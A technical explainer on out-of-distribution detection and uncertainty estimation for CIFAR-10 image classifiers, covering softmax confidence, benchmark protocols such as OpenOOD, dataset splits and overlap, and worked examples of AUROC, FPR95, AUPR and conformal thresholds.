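# Out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation on CIFAR-10: methods, baselines and how to compare them

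## What the tests ask of an image classifier

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input to a trained model comes from a different source than the training data. Uncertainty estimation is the broader task of giving each prediction a score for how far to trust it. In image classification, a common way to detect out-of-distribution images is to look for high uncertainty. Researchers often test this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. They train a classifier on it, give the classifier pictures of something else, and check whether the uncertainty goes up.

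Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists its ten classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The dataset has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. The classes don't overlap. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and pickup trucks belong to neither. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, CIFAR-10 was originally meant for evaluating generative models in 2009 and was used as a classification benchmark only later. Its images are a subset of Tiny Images, a much larger collection. The repository notes that Tiny Images has been retracted because pictures gathered from the web may contain sensitive information, but CIFAR-10 has stayed in use.

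### From pixels to a predicted class

Take a test photograph of a frog. It enters the classifier as 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel. The layers of the network turn these into a shorter list, the feature vector, which has 512 entries in a ResNet-18 (a common small network). A final linear layer then computes ten weighted sums of the features, one per class. These are the logits, z₁ to z₁₀, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

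p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) write the full computation as softmax(g(f(x))), where f extracts features from the image x and g is the linear layer. Many uncertainty methods differ mainly in which stage's output they use.

Given a photograph of a house number, the same network can still only predict one of its ten classes, because it has no output for "none of these". The ten probabilities sum to one, so the largest is always at least 0.1. Nearly equal probabilities would be a warning, but the softmax can turn modest gaps between logits into high confidence. If nine logits are 0 and the frog logit is 4, the softmax gives "frog" a probability of 86%. If the frog logit is 6, the probability is 98%. Subtracting 100 from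 all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A picture that matches every class badly can therefore get the same confident prediction as one that matches a single class well, if the gaps between the logits are the same.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute classifiers' false confidence to the fast-growing exponential in the softmax function. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its predicted class an average probability of 91%.

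Entropy condenses the ten probabilities into one number that measures how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

A prediction that puts all its probability on one class has entropy 0. An even split between two classes has entropy ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms), and an even split over all ten has ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The 86% frog prediction above, with the remaining 14% spread evenly over the other nine classes, has entropy 0.71 nats. That is slightly more than the even two-class split, even though its top probability is far higher. Entropy and top probability can rank the same two images in opposite orders because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided.

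### What counts as out-of-distribution

The frog from the CIFAR-10 test set is in-distribution (ID), and the house number is out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a standard benchmark suite for this task, defines an image as ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier if its true class is one of the ten, and OOD if its true class is anything else, such as "apple" or "mountain". Going from a frog to an apple is a semantic shift, a change in what the picture shows. A covariate shift changes only how the picture looks. For example, *OpenOOD v1.5* counts a blurred photograph of a dog as ID because the correct label is still "dog".

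They also offer a formal definition, having found none in earlier work. Roughly, a source is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training source has almost none. Taken literally, this seems to include a heavily blurred dog, since a set of sharp photographs contains almost nothing like it. In practice, then, tests rely on the label rule, which has borderline cases of its own. A pickup truck is OOD for CIFAR-10 by Krizhevsky's definitions, yet few people would call the answer "truck" a serious mistake. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that once covariate shifts are considered, deciding which images are "outliers" becomes highly subjective. House numbers are popular in tests partly because nobody disputes that they are OOD. OOD sets that resemble CIFAR-10 more closely (near-OOD, as opposed to far-OOD)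 are harder both to detect and to define.

However OOD is defined, a detector computes an uncertainty score S(x) for each image and flags the image as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold. The score can be one minus the top softmax probability, or the entropy of the softmax output. Lowering λ catches more OOD images but also flags more ID images by mistake. The right balance depends on the application, so researchers who compare scores usually leave λ unspecified and report AUROC, the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image.

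### Two reasons to be uncertain

Uncertainty is aleatoric when the information needed to classify an image is missing from the image itself. If a CIFAR-10 photograph is so small and smudged that half of all people would call it a cat and half a dog, more training photographs would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data of the relevant kind, so more of that data would reduce it. The uncertainty about the house number is epistemic, because anyone can read it and the classifier could learn to handle it if someone added house numbers to the training data as a separate class.

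A good prediction for the ambiguous animal is 50% cat and 50% dog, with an entropy of 0.69. The house number has no such target, because it belongs to none of the ten classes. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) points out that aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning outside the training distribution, because it measures ambiguity between classes that one might actually observe for the input. The softmax output for an OOD input depends on accidents of training. In the paper's example of five networks trained on the same simple data, softmax entropy was reliably high only at the ambiguous ID points. At OOD points, it could be low in one network and high in another. Entropy from a single network is therefore a fair measure of aleatoric uncertainty but an unreliable measure of epistemic uncertainty.

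CIFAR-10 images are mostly unambiguous, so they seldom expose a score that mixes up aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) suggest that this lack of aleatoric uncertainty may explain why two measures that differed substantially on a tabular dataset gave similar results on CIFAR-10. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty can at least be checked against CIFAR-10H, a companion dataset that records the votes of many human annotators on CIFAR-10 images. The share of votes for each class stands in for its true probability.

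Researchers can't collect votes on what a network has failed to learn, so they also use OOD detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues describe the reasoning, which is that an image from a source the model never saw is the clearest case of ignorance. A good epistemic measure should separate frogs from house numbers, but a score could also separate them by an incidental property, such as contrast, and be of little use for measuring ignorance in general.

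### Four jobs under one heading

Papers on uncertainty tend to start with the same problem, that classifiers fail without warning, but then test quite different things. The tests cover at least four tasks, and a method can do well at one and badly at another.

Detecting the classifier's own errors, like detecting OOD images, relies on a score and a threshold, but the target is an ID image with a wrong prediction. Suppose the classifier labels a cat photograph "dog" and gives it a high uncertainty score. That score is a success in a test of error detection but a false alarm in a test of OOD detection, because the cat is ID. Jaeger and colleagues' main criticism of the usual OOD protocol is that it rewards a score for being low on ID images the classifier gets wrong, although most papers that use the protocol state that their purpose is to detect mistakes.

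*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) shows the conflict by comparing two ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix slightly raised accuracy and improved the detection of handwritten digits as OOD, but it made the network's confidence less reliable for predicting its errors on CIFAR-100. The paper proposes computing two scores, one for whether the image is ID and one for whether the predicted label is right, and accepting a prediction only if each score passes its own threshold.

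A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between the two. Calibration is independent of how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. A classifier that reports 95% confidence for every test image and gets 95% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help identify the errors. Halving every confidence value of a calibrated classifier would ruin its calibration without changing the ranking.

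The remaining task is to stay accurate under covariate shift. The usual test set is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption (such as noise, blur, weather effects and compression) at five levels of severity to the CIFAR-10 test images and keeps the original labels. The main measure is accuracy, and the test doesn't require a detector. The terminology can mislead newcomers. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026), for example, describes its CIFAR-10-C experiment under the heading of out-of-distribution robustness, though every image in it is ID by the label rule. Jaeger and colleagues sensibly treat robustness as a way to prevent failures and a confidence score as a way to catch those that still occur.

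The best uncertainty measure depends on the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compared measures across tasks and found no overall winner. For selective prediction, in which a classifier may abstain on the images it is least certain about, the best measure was the one built from the same loss used to evaluate the result. For OOD detection, it was mutual information, which measures disagreement among several networks. A claim that a method "improves uncertainty" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which task was tested.

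### The origin of the task, and why CIFAR-10 persists

Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the first two of these jobs as related problems. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with making it easy to study by reusing existing datasets instead of collecting special anomalies. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, used the test set as ID data, and used scene photographs and random-noise images as OOD data. They scored each image by its maximum softmax probability (MSP) and treated low values as a sign of trouble.

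The classifier gave the scenes an average top probability of 72%, which at face value is fairly confident. But most CIFAR-10 images scored higher, so the AUROC for telling the two apart was 95%. For noise it was 97%. The classifier's wrong predictions had an average top probability of 80%, and the AUROC for detecting them was 93%. These 2016 figures illustrate the paper's main lesson, that a probability can be a poor measure of confidence and still be useful for ranking.

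The baseline still compares well with other methods on some tests, but not on all of them. In the large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues in 2022, which covered several datasets and kinds of shift, a simple softmax score was the best method overall for detecting failures. In the 2026 benchmark in *probly*, run on ImageNet (over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes), a single ordinary network was still highly competitive at selective prediction, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it on far-OOD detection.

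That last comparison did not use CIFAR-10 for its OOD tests, and Zhang and colleagues had already written in 2023 that larger datasets such as ImageNet "obviously carry greater importance". CIFAR-10 is still used mainly because training on it is fast. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) reports that result and puts a standard ResNet-18 run at about five minutes. Jordan also calculates that it takes about 133 training runs to confirm an accuracy gain of 0.02 percentage points against the normal variation between runs. At five minutes each, those runs take about 11 hours on one GPU.

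Uncertainty research also involves many repeated training runs. An ensemble needs several networks for a single result, and Mukhoti and colleagues averaged their main CIFAR-10 comparison over 25 runs. The *probly* benchmark uses CIFAR-10 for active learning. The experimenter adds 1,000 labelled images in each of nine rounds and repeats the procedure five times for every method.

The other reason to use CIFAR-10 is that a new method can be compared with a decade of published results. Many authors now report it as one dataset among several. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, gives results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. This seems appropriate, because Hofman and colleagues found in their active-learning experiments that the order of methods can change considerably from one dataset to the next, and they warn against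 drawing strong conclusions from any single one.

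## Choosing the test images, the splits and the network

Every AUROC for OOD detection compares ID images, which here come from CIFAR-10, with OOD images that the researcher chooses. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues charted those choices in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Yang, Wang and colleagues had already complained in the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), that some authors report only the datasets on which their methods do well. Two protocols are now common enough for readers to compare a new result with older ones. One is OpenOOD v1.5, and the other developed in papers on uncertainty estimation.

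### The two protocols

Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 for OpenOOD v1.5 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. They use stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, batches of 128 images, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls along a cosine curve. They train three networks from scratch for each method and report the mean and standard deviation, whereas the first version of the benchmark used one run. Ordinary training gives 95.1% accuracy.

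They then test each network on six OOD sets. The near-OOD group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet at reduced size. Both show specific objects such as bottles and apples, as CIFAR-10 does. The far-OOD group consists of MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures (surface patterns) and Places365 (scenes), which differ from CIFAR-10 in what they show and in low-level statistics. The two main results are the average AUROC over the near-OOD sets and over the far-OOD sets. Each dataset has equal weight within its group, although Places365 has about 35,000 images and Textures fewer than 6,000.

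*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) follows the other protocol. Its main network is a WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times as many channels per layer as the basic design. It also tests a ResNet-50, and it averages every figure over five random seeds. It follows the SNGP paper in using CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD sets, and adds Tiny ImageNet. SNGP combines a constrained network with an approximate Gaussian process. Mukhoti and colleagues also use SVHN and Tiny ImageNet to test DDU.

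Pinto and colleagues report the three sets separately, which is more informative than an average. For example, training only on blended images (mixup) lowered their WideResNet's AUROC by 8.5 points on SVHN but by only 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet. An average over the three sets would also be hard to compare with OpenOOD's figures, because two of the sets are near-OOD and one is far-OOD.

The choice of network is independent of the choice of images. The pytorch-ood library includes an example that runs Zhang and colleagues' six test sets on a WideResNet instead of a ResNet-18. Someone proposing a new method could do the same with a WideResNet-28-10 and report results for each of the six sets, along with the two group averages. Readers used to either protocol could then find the figures they expect. They still couldn't copy old results from one protocol into a table of the other, because the WideResNet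 is a stronger classifier than the ResNet-18 (it reached 96.1% accuracy after ordinary training in Pinto and colleagues' experiments).

### The OpenOOD splits and the errors they prevent

Zhang and colleagues divide the images for the CIFAR-10 benchmark as follows.

| Purpose | Images |
|---|---|
| ID training | 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images |
| ID validation | 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| ID test | the other 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
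| OOD validation | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes |
| Near-OOD test | CIFAR-100; Tiny ImageNet without the 20 validation classes and without 1,203 overlapping images |
| Far-OOD test | MNIST; SVHN; Textures; Places365 without 1,305 overlapping images |
| OOD training (only for methods that use it) | TIN-597, images from 597 other ImageNet classes |

The overlapping images are pictures in an OOD set that belong to a CIFAR-10 class. If they stay in, a detector loses points for recognising them correctly. Tiny ImageNet's test set has 10,000 images, so about 12% of it overlaps. A perfect detector would rank the other 88% above every ID image, but it could rank the overlapping 12% no better than chance. Its AUROC would be 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.5, or 94%. That six-point loss is more than twice the gap between plain MSP and the best post-hoc method on near-OOD images in Zhang and colleagues'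 comparison. Anyone who compares Tiny ImageNet figures from two papers should therefore check whether both removed the overlap.

The number of removals varies slightly. Yang and colleagues give 1,207 for Tiny ImageNet in the first version of OpenOOD. A difference of four images has no practical effect, but using the benchmark's own image lists, which its evaluation software downloads automatically, is safer than filtering the dataset again by hand.

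Zhang and colleagues do not list any removals from CIFAR-100, although its pickup truck class is a borderline case of overlap with CIFAR-10. The class makes up only 1% of the test images, so the effect is small.

Artefacts cause the opposite problem by making the test too easy. Zhang and colleagues leave out two older OOD sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because their images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. The R stands for "resize". Shrinking a large photograph by keeping only one pixel in every few makes its edges jagged, unlike the edges in CIFAR-10 photographs. A network can detect the jagged edges without using any information about the objects, and its near-perfect AUROC then reflects the resizing method.

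Of the six sets, CIFAR-100 protects best against this error. Like CIFAR-10, it is a subset of Tiny Images, so the two differ little except in their classes. Tiny ImageNet comes from another source and has to be shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, so a method that does much better on it than on CIFAR-100 may be exploiting artifacts of the resizing. In open-set recognition, a closely related task, researchers split CIFAR-10 itself into six ID classes and four OOD classes. This removes nearly all differences in source, but Zhang and colleagues consider a six-class problem too small to represent realistic settings.

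The validation outliers are for tuning. Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as how many neighbouring training images to consult, and several influential papers chose them using results on the test outliers. This makes the published AUROC too optimistic, because the unfamiliar images aren't available in advance in real use. In OpenOOD, the experimenter tries each candidate setting on the 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD validation images, keeps the one with the highest AUROC, and uses it for the final test. Zhang and colleagues also use these validation images to choose among the copies of a network saved during training.

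The 20 validation classes never appear in the test, so the rule prevents tuning on the test classes. However, their images also come from Tiny ImageNet and share its look, so a method with many settings could still gain an advantage on that one set. Pinto and colleagues cross-validate their hyperparameters on 10% of the test set and remove that part before the final test. Both protocols take validation images from the test set and leave the training set whole.

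A similar rule applies to methods that train on outliers, which teach the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of OOD images. If apples appear both in that collection and in the test, the classifier has only learned that apples belong to an extra category, which is ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues admit that the first version of OpenOOD had this flaw.

To build TIN-597, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet. They then used WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, to remove 203 classes related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. None of the remaining classes appear in the test data, but the images are still ImageNet photographs, as are those in Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training ones. On CIFAR-10, it produced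 their best near-OOD average but not their best far-OOD average. A fair comparison should list methods trained on outliers separately from those that see only CIFAR-10.

### Changes to OpenOOD since its 2023 release

The CIFAR-10 benchmark has stayed the same while the software around it has grown. GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, a June 2026 copy of the project's documentation, lists v1.5, from June 2023, as the latest release, with the same two near-OOD and four far-OOD sets. Its latest news item, from November 2024, announces that the v1.5 paper was published in a journal. The public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), ranks methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet benchmarks, plus full-spectrum versions of the ImageNet ones.

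An earlier edition of OpenOOD's documentation, with news up to October 2023, lists 22 methods for OOD detection, and the 2026 copy lists 41. The list of data augmentations grew from three to eight and now includes RegMixup. DDU is not in the 2026 list, so a researcher who wants to compare a new method with both RegMixup and DDU has to add DDU to the software or run it separately.

Stable test sets make published results reusable. Denipitiyage (2026) compares a new training method, RankOOD, with OpenOOD's existing results on near-OOD detection, and Krumpl (2026) follows the OpenOOD rules strictly, including the use of held-out ID and OOD images for tuning. The drawback is that researchers have had more than three years to design methods against the same six sets. Even if each experimenter tunes on validation outliers instead of the test sets, the field as a whole can still keep the ideas that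 happen to work on those sets.

### Pictures that look different but keep their labels

Pinto and colleagues use three test sets for covariate shift, all with CIFAR-10's ten classes. From CIFAR-10-C, they use 15 of the 19 corruption types and average accuracy over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Two CIFAR-10-C figures are comparable only if they cover the same corruptions.

CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 contain new photographs that researchers collected by imitating how CIFAR-10 was assembled. The images have no added blur or noise. They test whether a classifier can handle the small, unplanned differences between rounds of collection, which Pinto and colleagues call natural covariate shift.

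Pinto and colleagues' ordinary WideResNet correctly classified 96.1% of the original test images, 90.7% of CIFAR-10.1, 84.8% of CIFAR-10.2 and 76.6% of CIFAR-10-C. CIFAR-10-C is the hardest of the three shifted sets, but the results for AugMix suggest that the other two are still useful. AugMix trains a network to give consistent predictions for randomly altered copies of an image. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10-C but by only about one point on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Pinto and colleagues suspect that AugMix's alterations, though not the same as the test corruptions, are similar enough to give it an advantage on synthetic shifts. The natural sets, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, are therefore a useful check on any method that alters its training images, including RegMixup.

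### Should a detector flag a blurred dog?

So far the corrupted images have served only to test accuracy. They can also be used to test a detector, but researchers disagree about what score it should give them.

Full-spectrum detection counts covariate-shifted images of the known classes, such as blurred photos of dogs, as ID. The experimenter adds these images to the ordinary ID test images, leaves the OOD images unchanged, and measures how well the score separates the two groups. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog something new. They also point out that a system usually withholds its prediction when the detector flags an image, so a detector that flags blurred images wastes any robustness to blur the classifier has.

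Current detectors react to this shift. On ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points when Zhang and colleagues added the shifted images. For MSP, it fell from 76% to 61%. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of classes, had the smallest drop, about seven points.

The argument for flagging the dog is based on epistemic uncertainty. DDU treats an image as unfamiliar if its features lie in a region with few training examples. A classifier trained only on sharp photographs may place a heavily blurred dog in such a region, and a high score would then correctly reflect how little relevant data the classifier has seen. The correct label is still "dog", but that doesn't help if the network can no longer recognise the dog. The accuracy figures support this view. Pinto and colleagues' ordinary WideResNet was wrong six times as often on CIFAR-10-C as on clean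 images, and in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, accuracy fell from 76% to 54% when the shifted images were added to the test set.

Which view is right depends on how the flag is used. If flagged images go to someone who looks for new classes, flagging the blurred dog is a false alarm. If a flag means "do not rely on this prediction", the detector should pass a blurred dog that the classifier still recognises and flag one that it calls a frog. For this second use, the test has to check each prediction against its label, because a test that counts every corrupted image as OOD penalises the detector for passing the recognised dog, and a full-spectrum test penalises it for flagging the misclassified one.

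The choice also matters for open-set test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps learning from the images it receives after deployment. It should learn from the blurred dogs and ignore the house numbers. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested such methods on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. They did poorly at balancing accuracy on ID images against rejection of OOD ones, and they used some OOD images in their updates.

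The same score can have very different AUROCs under the two conventions. For example, a score might always be low for clean CIFAR-10 images and high for corrupted and OOD images, with the same distribution for both. Its standard AUROC would be 100%, as would its AUROC for detecting corrupted images if they count as OOD. In a full-spectrum test with one corrupted image for every clean one, its AUROC would fall to 75%, because it separates OOD images perfectly from the clean half of the in-distribution set but only at chance level from the corrupted half.

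The proportions also matter. OpenOOD has full-spectrum benchmarks only for ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues draw 10,000 images at random from the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. On CIFAR-10, researchers have to choose their own mixture. If they added all 75 corrupted versions of every test image, the same imaginary score would get 51%. A full-spectrum figure for CIFAR-10 therefore means little unless researchers report which corruptions they used and how many images of each.

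## Computing and reading the measures

Once the test images and the network are fixed, an evaluation needs only an uncertainty score for every image and the ten class probabilities for every ID image. Three common measures describe how well the scores separate ID from OOD images, and three others describe how good the probabilities are.

| Measure | Question it answers | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
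| AUROC | How often does an OOD image score higher than an ID image? | ID and OOD |
| FPR95 | If the detector handles 95% of one group correctly, how much of the other group does it get wrong? | ID and OOD |
| AUPR | What share of the flagged images is really OOD, averaged over thresholds? | ID and OOD |
| ECE | How far is confidence from accuracy? | ID with labels |
| Negative log-likelihood | How much probability did the correct class get? | ID with labels |
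| Brier score | How far are all ten probabilities from the correct answer? | ID with labels |

The last three require a correct answer among the ten classes. They work for a blurred dog but not for a house number.

### Eight scores worked by hand

Suppose four CIFAR-10 images get uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD images get 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, a survey of the same task for network-shaped data, gives the general formula for AUROC, with half credit for ties (*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, 2025):

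AUROC = Pr(S_OOD > S_ID) + ½ Pr(S_OOD = S_ID)

The four OOD images and four ID images form 16 pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The OOD images with scores of 0.7 and 0.9 rank above all four ID images, and those with scores of 0.4 and 0.5 each rank above three. The OOD image therefore ranks higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and computing that area gives the same result. The curve plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of ID images falsely flagged as the threshold drops from the top score to the bottom. It reaches a height of one half before the first false alarm (the ID image at 0.6), then rises to 1 before the next. The area is ¼ × ½ + ¾ × 1, or 87.5%.

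The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing a score from 0.9 to 900 has no effect if the order stays the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the AUROC also stays the same if the two groups swap roles and every score changes sign. A reader therefore doesn't need to know which group a paper treats as positive.

FPR95 is different. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold has to catch at least 95% of the OOD images, and the measure is

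FPR95 (OOD positive) = ID images flagged / all ID images

With only four OOD images, catching 95% means catching all four. The threshold must drop to 0.4, which also flags the ID image at 0.6, so FPR95 is 25%. If ID is the positive class, the threshold has to accept at least 95% of the ID images, and the measure becomes

FPR95 (ID positive) = OOD images accepted / all OOD images

Accepting all four ID images means accepting every image with a score up to 0.6. This includes the OOD images at 0.4 and 0.5, so FPR95 is 50%. The same eight scores can give two figures, one twice the other.

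Both versions are in current use. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive in OpenOOD v1.5, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID as positive. Some descriptions mix the two. *GOLD* (2025), a paper on detecting OOD data in graphs, defines FPR95 as an error on OOD examples but explains it a few lines later as an error on ID examples. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD the positive class but measures the false positive rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. Taken literally, that definition would give every detector a rate of 5%. Anyone copying an FPR95 figure into a comparison should check the evaluation code if the paper's definition is unclear.

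Treating ID images as positive is closer to how a detector works in use, because the threshold comes from ID images alone and stays the same for every OOD set. With OOD images as positive, the threshold depends on the images the detector is supposed to find, so it changes when the experimenter replaces SVHN with CIFAR-100. That version is still useful for measuring how many false alarms come with catching nearly all OOD images.

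### AUPR and the sizes of the test sets

Precision is the share of flagged images that are really OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images flagged. AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, is commonly computed as average precision:

AUPR = Σ (R_j − R_{j−1}) P_j

Here P_j and R_j are precision and recall after flagging every image down to the j-th highest distinct score, with R₀ = 0. In the worked example, the first two flagged images are OOD, so precision is 1 after each. The ID image at 0.6 comes next and leaves recall unchanged. Precision is 0.75 after the OOD image at 0.5 and 0.8 after the one at 0.4. Each OOD image adds a quarter to recall, so AUPR is the average of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.8, or 88.75%. With ID as the positive class and the order reversed, the same calculation gives 91.7%.

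If we now replace each ID image with ten copies that have the same score, the AUROC stays at 87.5%. AUPR with OOD as positive falls to 63%, even though the detector is the same, because the ID image at 0.6 has become ten false alarms.

A random score has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positive images in the test. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images as ID and SVHN's 26,032 as OOD, a random score gets about 72% (26,032 / 36,032) if OOD is positive and 28% if ID is positive. An AUPR of 90% is therefore a much stronger result with ID as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel print the random score's value beside each result for this reason. When they tested their CIFAR-10 classifier against scene photographs, its AUPR was 97% with OOD as positive (67% for a random score) and 89% with ID as positive (33% for a random score).

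Many papers nevertheless recommend AUPR for imbalanced data. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can be too optimistic when OOD examples are rare and calls AUPR more suitable. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes this general preference and shows that the two measures differ mainly in how they weight errors. To compute AUROC, take each OOD image, find the share of ID images that score above it, average those shares and subtract the result from 1. AUPR divides each share by the proportion of all images above that score before averaging, then multiplies the average by the share of ID images in the test before subtracting from 1. It therefore gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking.

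That weighting suits someone who will inspect only the highest-scoring images. When methods are compared for no particular use, McDermott and colleagues see no reason to value one correction of the ranking above another, which favours AUROC. Their argument seems right for CIFAR-10 tests too. An AUPR computed on a test set that is 72% house numbers is a poor guide to precision in a system where OOD images are rare.

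### When OOD images are rare

Precision in use depends on the base rate π, the proportion of incoming images that are OOD:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

TPR is the share of OOD images that a detector flags, and FPR is the share of ID images it flags. If a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, and the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of the same width, its AUROC is 99%. That would be an excellent result on any of the OpenOOD sets.

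Suppose 10,000 images arrive and 1% of them are OOD. The detector flags 95 of the 100 OOD images and 495 of the 9,900 ID images, so about five out of six flagged images are ID. If only one image in 1,000 were OOD, about 98% of the flagged images would be ID. On the full SVHN and CIFAR-10 test sets, the same detector would have a precision of 98%.

The AUROC of 99% is correct in all three cases, but it compares one OOD image with one ID image, so it doesn't reflect how many more ID images there are. Raising the threshold makes most alarms correct but misses more OOD images. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that flags 0.5% of ID images catches about 76 of the 100 OOD images and raises about 50 false alarms.

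*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for this kind of problem because a small false positive rate can still produce many false detections. It also rejects AUPR, and instead maximises recall while limiting the proportion of detections that are false. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in reinforcement learning, similarly advises choosing a detector by a stated priority, such as ranking or false alarms, rather than by AUROC alone. Reporting the false positive rate at one or two low thresholds in a CIFAR-10 paper would let readers apply their own base rate.

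### Setting a threshold from ID images alone

A researcher can control the false alarm rate without any OOD images, using ID images that the network did not train on. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a standard procedure from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into statistical guarantees:

1. Choose the acceptable false alarm rate α.
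2. Compute the uncertainty scores of N held-out ID images and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and flag any new image that scores above it.

With the 1,000 ID validation images in OpenOOD and α = 5%, the position is 0.95 × 1,001, rounded up to 951. If a new ID image comes from the same source as the validation images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when ranked with theirs. It exceeds the 951st validation score only if it takes one of the top 50 places, and the probability of that is 50/1,001, just under 5%.

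The threshold should be set on validation images rather than training images. The network has already fitted the training images, so their uncertainty scores tend to be too low, which would make the threshold too low as well. The validation images should also be separate from those used to tune the detector, because tuning may have lowered the scores of those images in particular.

The 5% guarantee is an average over possible validation sets, so the false alarm rate from any one set can exceed 5%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) demonstrates this by splitting about 530,000 SVHN images into 53 validation sets of 10,000 and measuring the false alarm rate for each. The rates followed a beta distribution, as theory predicts. For 1,000 validation images and α = 5%, that distribution puts the true rate between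 about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of validation sets. For α = 0.5%, the range is about 0.2% to 1% because only four validation images lie above the threshold, so a threshold this strict needs many more than 1,000 images.

A more cautious procedure sets the threshold so that, with high probability, the false alarm rate stays below α for the particular validation set used. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives such a guarantee, provided the validation set is large enough, and tests it with CIFAR-10 as ID data. Novello and colleagues apply the same caution to AUROC. They raise the estimated false positive rates enough to be 99% sure of not understating them, then recompute the area. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, this lowered the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 87.7% to 86.6%. Most other methods also lost about a point, which is often more than the gap between the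 best ones. The correction accounts only for the limited number of ID images, not for variation between training runs.

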